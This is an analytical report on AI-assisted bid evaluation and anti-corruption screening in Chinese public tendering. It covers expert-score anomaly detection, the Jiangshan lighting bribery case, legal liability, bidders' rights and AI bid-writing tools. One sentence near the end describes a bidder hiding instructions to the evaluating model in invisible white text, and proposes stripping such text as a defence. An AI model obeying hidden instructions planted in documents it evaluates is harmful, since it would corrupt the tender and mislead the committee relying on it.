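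A tool that learns from past bids will tend to reward what past bidders did. *An Interpretable Deep Learning System for Automatically Scoring Request for Proposals* (2020) describes an early example, a model that identifies the words and phrases that raised or lowered the marks of earlier bids. A bidder would gain nothing from describing a new method, because the phrases would not appear in those earlier bids.

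AI-ABES is less crude because engineers wrote its rules, but writing rules also requires anticipating what a good answer looks like. Zeng Zhen, the chief engineer who warned that AI may undervalue innovative plans, told Ji that its answer is only "relatively" the best.

A new sluice gate is usually built by putting a temporary dam around the site, pumping out the water and working on dry ground. For such a project, the system might look for 20 points in a plan, six of which concern the temporary dam: its height, leakage, pumps, flood protection, inspection and removal. One bidder proposes to make the gate structure in a factory and lower it into the river in sections. This method needs no temporary dam, so the plan covers only the other 14 points. The system would rate the plan as only 70 per cent complete, even if the method were faster and safer.

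An engineer who knows the method would see that the six points do not apply. A cost specialist might not, and would be reading a report that lists them as omissions. The AI's comments are therefore most likely to mislead the experts who most need its help. If experts also expect trouble for disagreeing with the AI, even the engineer may decide not to defend an unusual design.

Human committees can be conservative too, so committees using the system should be compared with committees working alone. The system could let an expert mark a point as "solved another way" and give a reason, so that the omission doesn't count against the bidder. Zhejiang could also test AI-ABES on unconventional plans that builders have since carried out successfully, and count how often it marks the new method as a gap in the plan.

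## Supervising review committees and re-examining old projects

Bribing an expert helps a bidder only if it changes the marks. Trading platforms now store those marks, so supervisors can look for favouritism during an evaluation or years after the contract is finished.

### How a system finds a suspicious score

Software can compare an expert's marks with the marks of colleagues, with the bidder's measurable qualifications, and with the expert's own record in other tenders. Wang Conghu told 凤凰网 that systems can already flag an expert who marks one company much higher than the other experts do. In this invented example, five experts mark the technical plans of four bidders out of 100:

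| Bidder | Average of experts 1–4 | Expert 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 70 | 76.4 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 78.0 |
| C | 79 | 69 | 77.0 |
| D | 76 | 95 | 79.8 |

The first four experts put D last, but expert 5's marks alone move it into first place. His marks average 76, slightly below his colleagues' 78.25, so a system that looked only for lenient or strict experts would miss him. It has to compare the gaps between the marks each expert gives different bidders. His colleagues place D 4 points below B, while he places it 25 points above.

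If three of the five experts had taken bribes, the same comparison would make the two honest ones look odd. It would also show nothing unusual if all five made the same error, which may have happened in two cases in Jiangxi province. In July 2026 a bidder complained about the evaluation for a new school building in Lushan. According to a notice from the city of Jiujiang, which governs Lushan, the committee had rejected a bid without sufficient reason, and the housing bureau banned five experts from compulsory tenders for half a year. The city of Yingtan reported that five experts on one committee lost their right to evaluate for six months because they had not followed the scoring method in the tender document. Neither city mentions AI or bribery.

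The committee's marks can be checked against the bidder's qualifications, which don't depend on the experts' judgment. Suppose companies with staff, credit ratings and past projects like D's usually get between 70 and 80 for their technical plans. If three bribed experts gave D 95 and the two honest ones gave it 76, its average would be 87.4, well above that range. But a company with modest qualifications can still write an excellent plan, and tenderers ask for technical plans partly to find such companies. A mismatch between marks and qualifications is therefore little more than a reason to read the plan again.

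An expert's history can show whether a high mark was a one-off. Lü gives the example of an expert who marks particular companies abnormally high over a long period. Suppose expert 5 has marked company D in eight tenders, each time above his colleagues' average. If each mark were equally likely to fall above or below that average, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But in a province with 10,000 expert-company pairs that had each met in eight tenders, about 39 would have such a record by luck. The expert may also sincerely prefer how D builds things.

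Because tenderers usually draw experts at random, most experts will not meet the same company eight times. A profile will be most informative in small specialised fields, where the same people keep meeting and where Wang thinks random selection offers the least protection.

All these methods work only if the experts exist. A township government in Hukou county, also under Jiujiang, divided an 11.44-million-yuan environmental project into three lots, each below the 4-million-yuan threshold for compulsory tendering. The tendering agent then invented the experts, and no evaluation took place. Analysing marks could not have helped, but a simple check of the experts' names against the official list might have.

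### The Jiangshan lighting contract

The best-known case that began with a suspicious score comes from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang. Twenty-six companies bid for the first phase of an urban lighting project. The winner scored far above the average, although its qualifications and technical strength were unremarkable.

Several years later, the city's discipline commission used a supervision system to analyse data from old tenders. China Newsweek reports that the system raised two alerts about the lighting contract, one for unfair experts and one for bid-rigging. Lü says the system detected the mismatch between the winner's marks and its actual qualifications. He does not mention a comparison between individual experts.

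Investigators followed the alerts to Feng Jiang, who had headed the financing and construction section of the city's state-owned asset management service centre. Reuters, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the authorities detained him in January 2025. After solving the lighting case, investigators ran the system again on other projects that he and the other suspects had worked on. They also uncovered his part in the 2020 purchase with the tailored parameters. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

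Feng was detained 13 months before the February 2026 guidelines came out, so the case did not result from them. CCTV broadcast the story in January 2026 as an example of technology in anti-corruption work.

The software found an unusual pattern in one company's marks, but not the money or the reason the experts had marked that way. People had to prove that the winner's owner had paid for help and that Feng had arranged it. Lü does not explain how the investigators got from the marks to Feng, which was perhaps the hardest step. Wang Rongfei of the local discipline commission told CCTV that there were too many tenders to look at each one, and that the data gave his team leads to follow.

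The accounts of the bribes differ. According to Lü, the winning bidder's owner paid 500,000 yuan and went through Feng to reach the person in charge of the tender. Reuters describes Feng as a middleman who took hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of review committees. Both versions could be true if the person in charge then pressured the experts, and 凤凰网 reports that someone interfered with them. Ma Jiangbo, a commentator on 凤凰网, writes that the recipients split the 500,000 yuan evenly but doesn't say how many there were. If there were two, Feng made 250,000 yuan from the lighting contract and a little over 450,000 in all, including the 2020 purchase.

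How much credit the software deserves depends on who took the money. If experts took bribes, the "unfair experts" alert correctly identified both the unfair marks and the people responsible. If only the person in charge did, the marks were still unfair, but the experts may just have given in to pressure. None of these accounts mentions a punishment for any expert or a bid-rigging ring among the 26 bidders, although a secret deal between the winner and the tenderer would also count as bid-rigging.

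The accounts also disagree about Feng's method. Xiong's *The Sword That Cuts Inward* links the lighting contract to technical parameters that only one contractor could meet, whereas 凤凰网 places the tailored parameters in the 2020 purchase. The second version is more plausible, since conditions that only one company could meet would probably not have attracted 26 bidders.

The term "AI" may overstate what was used in Jiangshan. Ma writes that such systems still mainly match data against rules that people wrote, and that language models mostly help with tasks such as guidance and drafting. Zhejiang turned the methods in more than 1,000 typical corruption cases into over 300 rules. Xiong quotes a provincial discipline official, Lin Jinteng, who compares each model to a layer of filter paper that data passes through. A rule such as "flag a winner whose marks are far higher than its qualifications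 suggest" would have been enough to raise the alert about the lighting contract. The CCDI seems wary of moving faster. In June 2026 it said it would build a language model for discipline work "steadily and prudently".

A single success is also little evidence of how often such alerts are right. The accounts do not report how many other Jiangshan contracts the system flagged, or how many of those were clean. Ma gives figures for Zhejiang's wider supervision system, which began in 2021 and covers 40 fields, from welfare payments to state assets. By August 2025 that system had raised 198,000 red alerts, of which officials had confirmed 73 per cent, and passed 59,000 leads to investigators.

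If the 73 per cent applies to all the alerts, officials confirmed about 144,500, but fewer than half that number became leads. Perhaps many of the alerts were correct but too minor to investigate. One alert in Ningbo exposed a village official who drew unemployment benefit while receiving a public subsidy. Officials can confirm a double payment by comparing two lists. A suspicious mark is much harder to confirm, because the expert who gave it may have had good reasons, so the rate for tendering alone could be much lower than 73 per cent.

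### Experts who depart from the AI

Zhejiang's water department monitors experts both during and after evaluations. Its evaluation system, AI-ABES, warns experts when their marks differ too much from the system's assessment. The department told Ji that the warnings are meant to make experts more careful and objective, not to replace their judgement. The department reviews the results afterwards, and large gaps can go on an expert's regulatory and credit record.

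The pilot in which the average gap reportedly fell by over 75 per cent, to 5.1 per cent, is hard to interpret. Ji does not name it or say how many experts took part. The average could also hide an extreme case, since it would still be 5.1 per cent if four experts agreed with the AI exactly and a fifth differed from it by 25.5 per cent. It is unclear whether the earlier gap comes from similar projects. If the older tenders were for dams and the pilot was for a simple river embankment, some of the improvement would have nothing to do with AI.

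Still, a fall of this size probably reflects some real change in how the experts worked. Better judgement may explain part of it, since the AI's comments direct all the experts to points that some used to overlook.

The warnings also give experts a reason to agree with the AI when it is wrong. An expert who corrects a mistaken assessment may trigger an alert and then have to defend the mark at the department's review, while copying the mistake triggers no alert. Experts who care about future work therefore have an incentive to stay close to the AI's marks when they are unsure, and perhaps sometimes even when they are confident that a different mark is right.

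The strength of the pressure depends on the consequences of a bad record, which Ji does not report. Experts might fear half-year bans like those in Jiangxi, but the experts banned there had, according to the authorities, evaluated bids wrongly. Disagreeing with software does not in itself breach any evaluation rule, and it would be a mistake to treat it like a wrong evaluation. The issue will become more pressing on 1 January 2027, when the national measures on credit in tendering take effect, because they also cover experts.

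The order in which experts and software score bids also matters. Guizhou province has divided the objective part of an evaluation into 44 checkpoints and the technical part into 256 points. Software goes through them first, and experts then review its work. Wang says that some places instead have the software and the experts score separately and then look into the differences. Separate scoring should measure agreement better because the experts cannot copy a score they have not seen, though they may still try to guess it if a large gap goes on their record.

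Zhejiang could find out which explanation is right by asking experts to enter a provisional mark before they see the AI's comments. The platform would save that mark, the final mark and the reason for any change. Suppose an expert lowers a mark from 82 to 74 after reading an AI comment that the plan has no flood precautions. If the precautions really are missing, the expert has learned something. If experts make the same change when the comments are vague, or when the AI has missed precautions on another page, they are conforming.

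The case for the warnings is stronger as a defence against bribery. Suppose, in the example with four bidders, that the AI's assessments match the honest marks and that a gap of 10 points sets off an alert. To avoid an alert, a bribed expert could raise D by at most 9 points and lower B by at most 9. With five experts, this would bring D 3.6 points closer to B, but D needs 4, so it would have to bribe a second expert. Even a crude limit could therefore make it more expensive to buy a contract, although it would do little when the honest marks of two bids are almost level, since a small change would then decide the result.

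The benefit depends on the AI's assessment being sound. If the AI undervalues an unusual design, the same limit stops honest experts from giving it a fair score. The department could reduce this harm and keep most of the protection by having an independent engineer read the expert's reasons before anything goes on the credit record. Experts could then score a design 20 points above the AI without penalty if they explained why, but would still be questioned if they could give no reason.

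### Going back over finished projects

Supervisors can apply similar checks to contracts that ended years ago. According to 凤凰网, at least four provincial-level regions (Anhui, Shanghai, Sichuan and Jiangxi) have been re-examining old construction projects in 2026. The customs service has built its own system.

One advantage of reviewing old projects is that a company may by then have paid a bribe it had only promised when it won, and a bid-rigging ring may have left a longer record of joint bids. But officials have also left their posts, companies have closed, and memories have faded.

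The published results vary a great deal:

| Programme | Projects covered | Alerts | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, construction | 12,000 reviewed | Not published | None |
| Anhui, construction | All since 2021, under an order of September 2026 | Not published | None for this review |
| Customs service | Data from more than 40,000 | Not published | Bid-rigging found in Nanning; no convictions reported |
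| Hubei, all tenders on the system | 66,935 screened | 121,913 | Still being checked |
| Wuhan, housing repair funds | Not published | 260 | 107 people under investigation; action against 57 |

Shanghai began trial operation of its platform on 28 May 2026 and has collected nearly 200 million records from every stage of construction projects. Lü reports that the platform has finished reviewing 12,000 old projects, but does not say how many alerts or cases resulted. The count shows that the platform can process many files, but not whether it finds problems in them.

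Anhui has published even less about its review. In September it ordered officials to go through every construction project since 2021 one by one, with people and AI checking the files. Lü does not report how many projects this involves. Hefei's model helped the police with 324 bid-rigging cases, but those cases predate the order, so they are not results of the review.

China Newsweek reports that the CCDI's team at the customs headquarters added a tendering module to an existing supervision platform in July 2026. The module has 65 models for high-risk patterns, covering 25 points before, during and after a tender. The models analyse how a project was evaluated, a person reviews the results, and investigators look further into whatever still seems abnormal.

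One such alert concerned the winning price of a project at Nanning Customs, in southern China. The headquarters team sent the discipline team there a written notice urging it to investigate. The local team visited 12 companies, mapped the connections among 44 companies that often won contracts, and found bid-rigging and corrupt exchanges of benefits. The case shows that an alert about one price can lead to a wider network of companies if investigators follow it up in person. China Newsweek does not name any suspects or report any convictions, so it is hard to know how serious the findings were.

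Hubei has the opposite problem, too many alerts. Its system has produced 121,913 from 66,935 projects, or about 1.8 per project, and officials are still checking them. If each alert took an hour to check, one official working 2,000 hours a year would need about 61 years. Most of the alerts must be minor or mistaken, unless nearly every tender in the province has a serious problem. If the alerts aren't ranked by seriousness, officials could spend months on missing signatures before reaching a rigged contract.

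The most complete results come from Wuhan, Hubei's capital, but the city's model covers only the funds that pay for repairs to residential buildings. Ma reports that it raised 260 alerts in about three months. Of these, 65, or a quarter, became leads for investigators, who opened cases against 107 people and took action against 57. An outsider can follow the alerts through to the investigations, but the figures do not show how many of the 107 people will be found guilty.

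One building company in Wuhan obtained repair work worth 66.1 million yuan at 116 residential compounds over five years. The system combined the repair ledgers with records of staff and of officials' actions. The company turned out to have only a few employees and no construction team, and many of the projects had left no trace of any work. Investigators uncovered bid-rigging and unlawful approvals and opened cases against nine public employees within a month.

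This evidence is much stronger than a high mark from an expert, who can have an honest reason for liking a plan, because a company without builders cannot have repaired 116 compounds by itself. The contracts averaged about 570,000 yuan, far below the threshold for compulsory tendering, so a tool limited to compulsory tenders would probably have missed them.

Contract values can provide similarly concrete evidence. The two road contracts in Wugang came to light because a model for detecting split projects flagged them, according to 凤凰网. The model needed only a few facts about each contract and could probably have flagged the three lots in Hukou too.

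Legal time limits can prevent punishment even when an alert is correct. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, departments generally cannot punish a violation that was not discovered within two years, or five in some cases that endanger life, health or financial security. Bid-rigging carries a maximum sentence of less than five years, so the Criminal Law normally allows five years to prosecute it. This may be one reason Anhui's review starts in 2021. Bribery carries longer sentences and longer time limits, so a review of a 2018 tender might still lead to an official's conviction for taking bribes when it is too late to prosecute the companies for bid-rigging.

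## Who decides, who is responsible, and how a bidder can object

Under the February 2026 guidelines, AI tools may only advise. By Werner's summary, final decisions and legal responsibility stay with the people involved, including bidders, experts and officials. This leaves open how much of the software's work a person has to check before approving it.

### "AI-led review with human assistance"

Before the guidelines came out, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said AI would move evaluation from the traditional, human-dominated model to "AI-led review with human assistance". Taken literally, this reverses the rule in the guidelines. Zhu quotes the remark in English and doesn't give its date or occasion.

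The two statements are compatible if Li was talking about who does most of the work and the guidelines are about who has the final say. Some local systems, including Guangzhou's, already divide the job this way. Inner Mongolia's state-owned power company has AI read and score all the bids before experts review them, according to Yang Wei's *内蒙古首家区属国企实现AI智能辅助评标* (2026). The software leads by going first, but the experts can overrule it. The company estimates that its experts now read at least 60 per cent less.

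If Li meant that the software's result should normally stand, that conflicts with the guidelines, which are better evidence of policy because they came later and eight agencies signed them. The NDRC also said in July 2026 that people should lead the development of AI, according to 证券时报 (Securities Times, 2026), but it was referring to AI in general.

### Changzhou's automated system

Changzhou's 2024 notice is harder to reconcile with the guidelines. It lists three city bodies as issuers, but its date lacks a month and day, so the published text may be a draft. Tenderers for building and municipal works can choose whether to use automated evaluation, but those that do must accept the system's results on the preliminary checks and the objective items.

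The review committee keeps some control. It confirms the system's check of the itemised prices. It also compares the proposed winners' certificates with the data the system used, removes any company that fails, and moves the next one up. Finally, it reviews ten valid bidders drawn at random, or all of them if there are fewer than ten. If the committee disagrees with the system about a bidder in this group, the committee's result stands, but the list of winning candidates does not change.

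Suppose 40 valid bidders compete for the county road, and the company that should have won comes twentieth because the system gave it the wrong credit score. The random check has a 25 per cent chance of picking that company. Even if the committee then corrects the score, the company still loses. A company whose bid the system wrongly rules invalid is worse off, because the random check covers only valid bidders and the notice provides for no other review of its bid.

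The committee can therefore remove a company that should not have won, but it cannot restore a rightful winner that the software has excluded. In effect, the software makes the final decision about the excluded company, which is hard to reconcile with the February guidelines.

The system deducts points for unbalanced pricing, which means charging a lot for some items and very little for others. This requires judgement about what a reasonable price is. The city could reply that most of the system's checks need no judgement, such as confirming from data the bidder entered that a licence is still valid at the bid deadline. It would still be safer for the committee to review every bid the system fails, and to let its corrections change the ranking.

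The 2024 fair competition rules forbid public bodies from adopting policies that impose a particular type of evaluation method or a specific trading tool on tenderers. Changzhou would probably break these rules if it made its system compulsory. Zhejiang's plan to have AI assist every water-project tender may raise the same question, although a tool that only comments on bids interferes less with the tenderer's choice.

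### Why the law relies on a committee

The Tendering and Bidding Law assigns bid evaluation to the review committee, and Ji reports that this is why Zhejiang treats AI as an aid. The eight agencies could not have transferred the committee's power to software through a policy document, because doing so would require a change in the law.

The committee exists partly to limit the tenderer's control over who wins. An official who evaluated the bids alone could easily choose a friend's company, so the law brings in outsiders. The national rules on review experts describe them as professionals who serve the tenderer independently. The law also forbids anyone from unlawfully interfering in the evaluation.

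It also makes each member personally responsible for their own opinion. A department can question an expert about a strange mark and ban that expert from future committees, but it can't do either to a program. Under the State Council's implementing regulations, a member who disagrees with the result must explain why in writing, and one who refuses to sign the report and gives no reasons is counted as agreeing. An expert who believes the software has misled the others therefore has to say so in writing.

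### A misread permit

Suppose eight companies bid for the road. One has a safety permit valid until March 2028, but the software reads the year as 2026 and marks the bid invalid. An expert should catch the error by opening the permit page. If nobody does, the committee rejects the bid. The tenderer may not catch the error either if the committee's report just records an expired permit.

The company then sees that it is not among the candidates. It can challenge the result in stages, under the implementing regulations and the general laws on administrative disputes:

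| Step | Deadline for the company | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to the result | While the candidates' names are on display, at least 3 days | The tenderer, within 3 days; the tender pauses until it replies |
| Complaint | 10 days after the company knew, or should have known, of the problem | The supervising department, normally within 30 working days of accepting the complaint |
| Administrative reconsideration | Normally 60 days after learning of the department's decision | Usually the local government |
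| Lawsuit | Normally 6 months after learning of that decision, or 15 days after receiving the reconsideration decision | A court |

The company cannot skip the objection and go straight to a complaint about the result. (It can challenge the tender document too, but must object at least ten days before the bid deadline.)

The misread permit should be easy to correct at the first step, because the company only has to point to the date. A dispute over a technical plan could take much longer. If the case reaches a court after construction has started, the judges may rule that the department acted unlawfully but leave the contract in place to protect the public interest. The company would then have to seek compensation, and it might struggle to prove that it would have won the bid.

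The experts and the tenderer may both be responsible for the mistake. The experts are responsible for rejecting the bid, and the regulations make no exception for those who relied on software. The rules on tenderers' duties give the tenderer the main responsibility for the legality and integrity of the tender.

The trading centre has a narrower role. Wei Yukun (2026), in *事关公共资源交易中心招标投标 多部门作出部署*, reports that the NDRC and six other departments issued measures in July that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under these measures, centres must record the whole process, warn people about irregular behaviour and report signs of lawbreaking. They may not carry out inspections or impose penalties, and their work does not replace the tenderer's responsibility. The measures also set requirements for centres' use of AI.

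Werner does not list the software supplier among those responsible. The supplier presumably answers to the system's buyer under their contract. An expert with a few minutes to check a page may therefore be punished for a fault that the supplier introduced. Liability gives experts a reason to check, but it does little about a fault that recurs in hundreds of tenders, because each committee sees only its own tender. A supervising department would have to compare objections from many tenders to find such a fault.

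Procedures for such cases are still developing. In late October 2026, with its province-wide rollout already under way, Zhejiang's water department told Ji that it still planned to improve how it handles objections to evaluation results.

Changzhou's notice allows tenderers and regulators to reject objections and complaints that arise because a bidder's entries in the company database do not meet the requirements. That is reasonable if the bidder made the mistake, such as typing the wrong date. The notice does not cover mistakes made by the system, so officials would need to establish whether the bidder or the system was at fault before rejecting a complaint.

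### What the bidder may see

Chinese tendering law gives bidders no general right to see an alert, and it requires committee members and staff to keep the assessment and comparison of bids secret. The power company's system in Inner Mongolia stores the reasons for each risk flag but passes them to the experts. A rejected bidder may therefore learn only the outcome, unless the tenderer explains it in reply to an objection.

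Some secrecy is justified because a bid-rigging ring that knew which passages had caused an alert could rewrite them for its next tender. Lü expects a "cat-and-mouse game" in which bid riggers change their methods once a model recognises the old ones.

But secrecy also makes it difficult to complain. The regulations require a complaint to include the necessary evidence, and a company that does not know why it lost has little to offer. When a bid simply fails a requirement, the tenderer could tell the company which one and which page of the bid the committee relied on. This would reveal nothing about the company's rivals and little about how the software detects collusion.

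A company has stronger rights if a department wants to punish it. The Administrative Penalty Law requires the department to disclose the facts, reasons and legal basis, and to consider the company's defence. If the company later sues, the department must prove the facts it based the penalty on. The company could then argue, for example, that the matching passages came from a standard manual. It might still not learn how the software calculated its score. The alert may never come up in court if it only prompted an inspection that found other evidence.

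### From a lead to proof

Guo Tao, the AI specialist who spoke to Lü, says that an alert is essentially a risk lead, not legal evidence. A score of 93 for likely collusion, for example, is only the software's assessment. The material behind an alert can be evidence, as with two cost files that have the same licence-key number, because an investigator can open both files and compare them.

How much more evidence investigators need depends on what they are trying to prove. Under the deeming rule, a supervising department needs only an abnormal similarity between bids, but to show that an expert favoured a company, it has to find out why the expert gave the mark. Lü writes that investigators must question people, obtain documents and check payments, and may also need to establish whether one person really controls several companies.

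A criminal case requires more. Under standards that prosecutors and police issued in 2022, bid-rigging warrants a criminal case if, for example, the winning contract is worth at least 4 million yuan, the illegal gains reach 200,000 yuan or the direct losses reach 500,000 yuan. The 10-million-yuan road would meet the first condition, but that only makes the case serious enough to pursue. Prosecutors still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bidders colluded, and they probably can't do so by relying on a rule that lets a department deem bidders to have colluded. Messages about prices or payments for cover bids would be much better evidence.

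Proof of bid-rigging does not establish bribery, which is a separate offence. Investigators must show that the official received a benefit and connect it to the official's position, as they did with the payment in the Jiangshan lighting case.

They also need to preserve the original alert, because developers update their models and running the same files again two years later could give a different result. The record should include the files, the model's version and output, and the reviewer's name. The new measures will require trading centres to keep electronic data from the tendering process, although Wei does not mention model versions.

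Since many alerts will concern honest tenders, investigators also have to be willing to drop a lead.

### Invented findings and misplaced trust

Large language models sometimes invent facts, or "hallucinate". The October 2025 guidelines from the CAC and the NDRC, which cover large models across government, address this risk. They give the models a "supportive" role and require departments to display warnings about the models' limits, label their output, keep logs and audit them regularly. Departments should also test a model before using it.

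The 2025 guidelines list manual review, real-time controls on output, and cross-checks between several models as ways to prevent hallucinations. Departments are to choose reasonable measures for the task, so the guidelines do not clearly require a person to review every result. They are written for government departments and may not cover a state-owned company that runs a tender. The February guidelines cover tendering specifically and leave the decision with people, but a person could make that decision without carefully checking the AI's output.

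If the software quotes a sentence that is not in the bid, an expert can find out in seconds by following the link to the page. A false report that something is missing, such as a flood plan, is harder to catch because there is no page to link to, and the expert may have to search the whole bid. The software could help by showing the passages that came closest to meeting the requirement.

Using one model for several steps is also risky. The 2025 guidelines encourage law enforcement staff to use AI to discover leads, write case reports, find similar cases and suggest how to proceed. If a model produces a false family link between two company owners when searching for leads, it may repeat the link in the case report, where the link looks like an established fact. Investigators should check each important fact in a source outside the model, such as the company register.

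People may also be too quick to trust a result that looks correct. Xinhua's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026) quotes an expert who praised the software's "highly defensible conclusions" after the lift purchase in Hefei. Defensible conclusions must appeal to someone who is personally responsible for the result, especially in Zhejiang, where disagreement with the AI can go on an expert's record.

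Cross-checks between models help less if the models make the same mistakes, such as misreading a blurred date. The trading centre could record whether an expert opened the relevant page before confirming that an item had failed. This would reveal failures that experts confirmed without looking at the page, though it would not prove that they read it carefully.

### Shared data and profiles of experts

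A bid-rigging investigation may need tender files, company registrations, court records and bank transfers. Different agencies hold these records, use different data standards and are sometimes unwilling to share. Guo told Lü that the platforms investigators use collect a lot of personal information and commercial secrets. He wants clear limits on who can see what, masking of sensitive details, and a record of every search.

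Combining records creates new risks. An expert's list of past tenders is fairly harmless on its own, but together with bank transfers and relatives' jobs it reveals much of a person's life. The combined record can also be misleading if the system confuses two people with the same name. The 2025 guidelines warn that correlating sensitive data can cause leaks, but they also urge agencies to build shared datasets.

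The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, limits this sharing. State organs may process personal information to carry out their legal duties, usually without consent, but only within their powers and as far as those duties require. They must normally tell the person concerned, unless this would obstruct their work, as it might in a corruption inquiry. The law protects individuals, so it covers experts and a bidder's project manager but not the bidding company.

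It also requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. These are decisions based on a program's analysis of things such as a person's behaviour or credit. If such a decision significantly affects someone's rights, the person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Whoever uses the system must assess its effect on personal information beforehand.

For a profiled expert, the difficult word is "solely". Three ways of using a profile show the difference:

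- The software finds that an expert often favours one company, and an official reads the old bids, questions the expert and imposes a six-month ban. A person has made this decision, so the right to refuse probably does not apply.
- The software removes experts with low credit scores from the random draw, and nobody reviews the list. This looks like a solely automated decision, and losing committee work could well count as a significant effect.
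- An official approves 500 proposed exclusions in an afternoon. There is a person in the process, but the expert could argue that the software made the decision.

Even when an official makes the actual decision, the expert can ask to see the personal information in the profile and have mistakes corrected, unless secrecy rules prevent it. These rights will matter more under the new national credit measures. Wei reports that the measures spell out when and how credit records can be used to restrict experts as well as companies. If an expert's record includes a score that differed from the AI's, the expert should at least be able to add the reason for it.

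### The draft revision of the law

The legislature's Standing Committee gave a 79-article draft revision of the Tendering and Bidding Law its first reading in June 2026. On technology, *China mulls law revision to improve bidding oversight, curb corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) reports only that the draft highlights innovation as a way to make bidding more efficient. Neither that report nor *招标投标法迎修订 完善监管措施防治腐败* (央视新闻 [CCTV News], 2026) mentions a new rule on who is liable when AI gets an evaluation wrong.

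The draft would still affect how people use the tools. NDRC deputy head Li Chunlin told CCTV that it puts more responsibility on experts, committee members and the bodies that manage the lists of experts, and raises the penalties for breaking the law. If those penalties cover careless approval of an AI result, experts will have more reason to check the result. The draft would also put the 15-year minimum for keeping tender records into the law itself.

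For compulsory tenders, the draft would require publishing the method used to choose the winner and the main reasons for the choice. A losing bidder could then check whether those reasons match the scoring rules, but might still not learn why its own bid failed.

The NDRC published an earlier draft of the revision for comment in December 2019, and a bill reached the legislature six and a half years later. It had its first reading in June, and Chinese bills normally go through three. Until the revision passes and takes effect, the current law applies and evaluation remains the committee's job.

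## Whether the tools can reduce corruption

The tools reduce corruption only if officials and companies cheat less because of them. Hefei, Guangzhou and Zhejiang have reported alerts, criminal cases and hours saved, but these don't measure whether the tools have reduced cheating.

### The chance of getting caught

Software can screen every tender, whereas supervisors in Guangzhou used to rely on complaints and spot checks, as Chen Zeyun reports. It can also recheck old files when a better model comes out. Feng Jiang, the official in the Jiangshan lighting case, told himself that nobody would discover what two people had done in private, according to Lü. An official who takes a bribe today risks being caught by any detector built before the legal time limits run out.

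Whether the tools deter bid rigging depends on the chance of getting caught. A company that would gain 600,000 yuan from a rigged tender, but lose 3 million if investigators caught it, profits on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in six.

Even when software screens every file, that chance depends on how many alerts investigators take up and how many cases they prove. If software flags 90 per cent of rigged tenders, and investigators take up a fifth of those alerts and prove half the cases they take up, the chance is only 9 per cent. A perfect detector would raise it to 10 per cent. Investigating twice as many alerts would raise it to 18 per cent, enough to make the fraud not worth the risk. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a backlog like Hubei's weakens deterrence more than losing a few percentage points of accuracy does.

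People also act on how likely they think they are to be caught, which they judge from news and gossip. The broadcast of Feng's case may have frightened more officials than the system that flagged him did. That fear will probably fade if they notice that most alerts have no consequences.

### Officials who avoid companies

Wang Conghu told 凤凰网 that some tenderers now hesitate to hold even normal meetings with companies. He attributes this to tougher enforcement, better rules and especially the use of AI to re-examine old projects. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that some officials expect to be watched.

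Fewer meetings are a gain if officials were using them to choose a winner, as the business owner who spoke to China Newsweek described.

But the rules on tenderers' duties also require market research. A hospital that has not spoken to scanner manufacturers may ask for a function that none of them offers, or copy its requirements from the one brochure it has, which would favour the manufacturer of that scanner even without a bribe. Fear of supervision is likely to change the behaviour of honest officials more than that of corrupt ones, who can meet a contractor at a relative's home. Guo Tao, the AI specialist, warned Lü that supervision should not disturb ordinary business or proper contact between officials and companies.

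The hesitation seems to do more harm than good. Tenderers could avoid much of the harm by announcing market consultations on the trading platform, letting any company attend and publishing the minutes.

### Bids written for the machine

Zhejiang's system applies the same standards to every bidder, but Ji warns that companies may study what the AI rates highly and use AI to write bids that match.

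Software that could help them is already on sale. *AI投标灵在重庆正式发布* (Yin Rui, 2026) describes AI投标灵, a bid-writing tool that two companies launched in Chongqing on 11 September 2026. The tool breaks a tender document into qualifications, technical requirements, scoring rules and grounds for rejection. It drafts a bid from the company's stored licences, past projects and old plans, then checks the draft for omissions, expired certificates and departures from the required parameters. Its makers say it takes five minutes to sort through a 500-page tender document and ten to draft a bid of 300,000 characters. It has more than 30,000 individual users and over 100 corporate clients.

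Bidders can legitimately use AI to plan bids and check their own compliance. According to Yin, the February guidelines promote both uses. A small builder without a bid-writing department may now be able to compete, and additional honest competitors make it harder for a bid-rigging ring to control a tender.

When bidders use AI drafting tools, the committee can learn less from their written plans. An evaluator might look for 20 points in a tunnel plan. Without a drafting tool, an experienced builder mentions 18 of them and a novice 12, so the count helps the committee judge who has built tunnels before. With the tool, both mention all 20, and the committee then has to check whether the novice has the engineers and machines to do what its plan describes. A dishonest bidder could also hide instructions to the evaluating model in white text on a white page, so platforms should remove invisible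 text before the model reads the bid.

Bid-rigging rings may benefit most, because they would no longer need to reuse one plan for several companies to save time. At ten minutes a draft, they could write five separate plans in less than an hour. These plans would probably share no typing errors and few unusual sentences, so a comparison like the one that flagged the two sewer bidders in Hefei might find nothing. Text matching may then become as easy to evade as checks on internet addresses.

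However, the ring still has to make one company win, so its other members must submit losing bids. They keep meeting in the same tenders, and somebody has to pay them. The ring can vary its prices and bring in new companies, but each extra company means another fee and more people who might talk. Patterns across many tenders should therefore stay useful for longer than matching text. Archived bids, such as those from 2021, also remain useful because the ring can't rewrite them.

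### Suppliers on both sides

Chongqing Guozi Data Services, one of the two companies behind AI投标灵, also presented an electronic tendering platform at the launch. It built the platform with the other, a subsidiary of the search company Baidu. At least one supplier therefore serves both tenderers and bidders.

Yin does not report that the bid-writing tool has access to the platform's data, or that the platform evaluates bids. The combination is still a risk, because a supplier that knows exactly how an evaluation tool assesses bids could build that knowledge into the product it sells to bidders without leaking any confidential files. If the same model both writes and evaluates plans, it may also fail to flag its own omissions, such as a missing flood precaution.

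Judging by public descriptions, not every supplier also sells bid-writing tools to bidders. iFLYTEK, which helped build Hefei's model, has deployed more than 200 AI agents on its procurement platform, according to *“AI+招投标”，科大讯飞发布招采全链路AI智能体平台* (Luo Yidan, 2026). The functions described there are for evaluating bids, not writing them. A trading centre could ask its suppliers what they sell to bidders and require separate staff and data for the two businesses.

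### What the tender file leaves out

A tender file starts only when the tender does, so if an official and a contractor agreed on the winner over dinner six months earlier, the only sign of the deal in the file may be a slightly narrow set of conditions.

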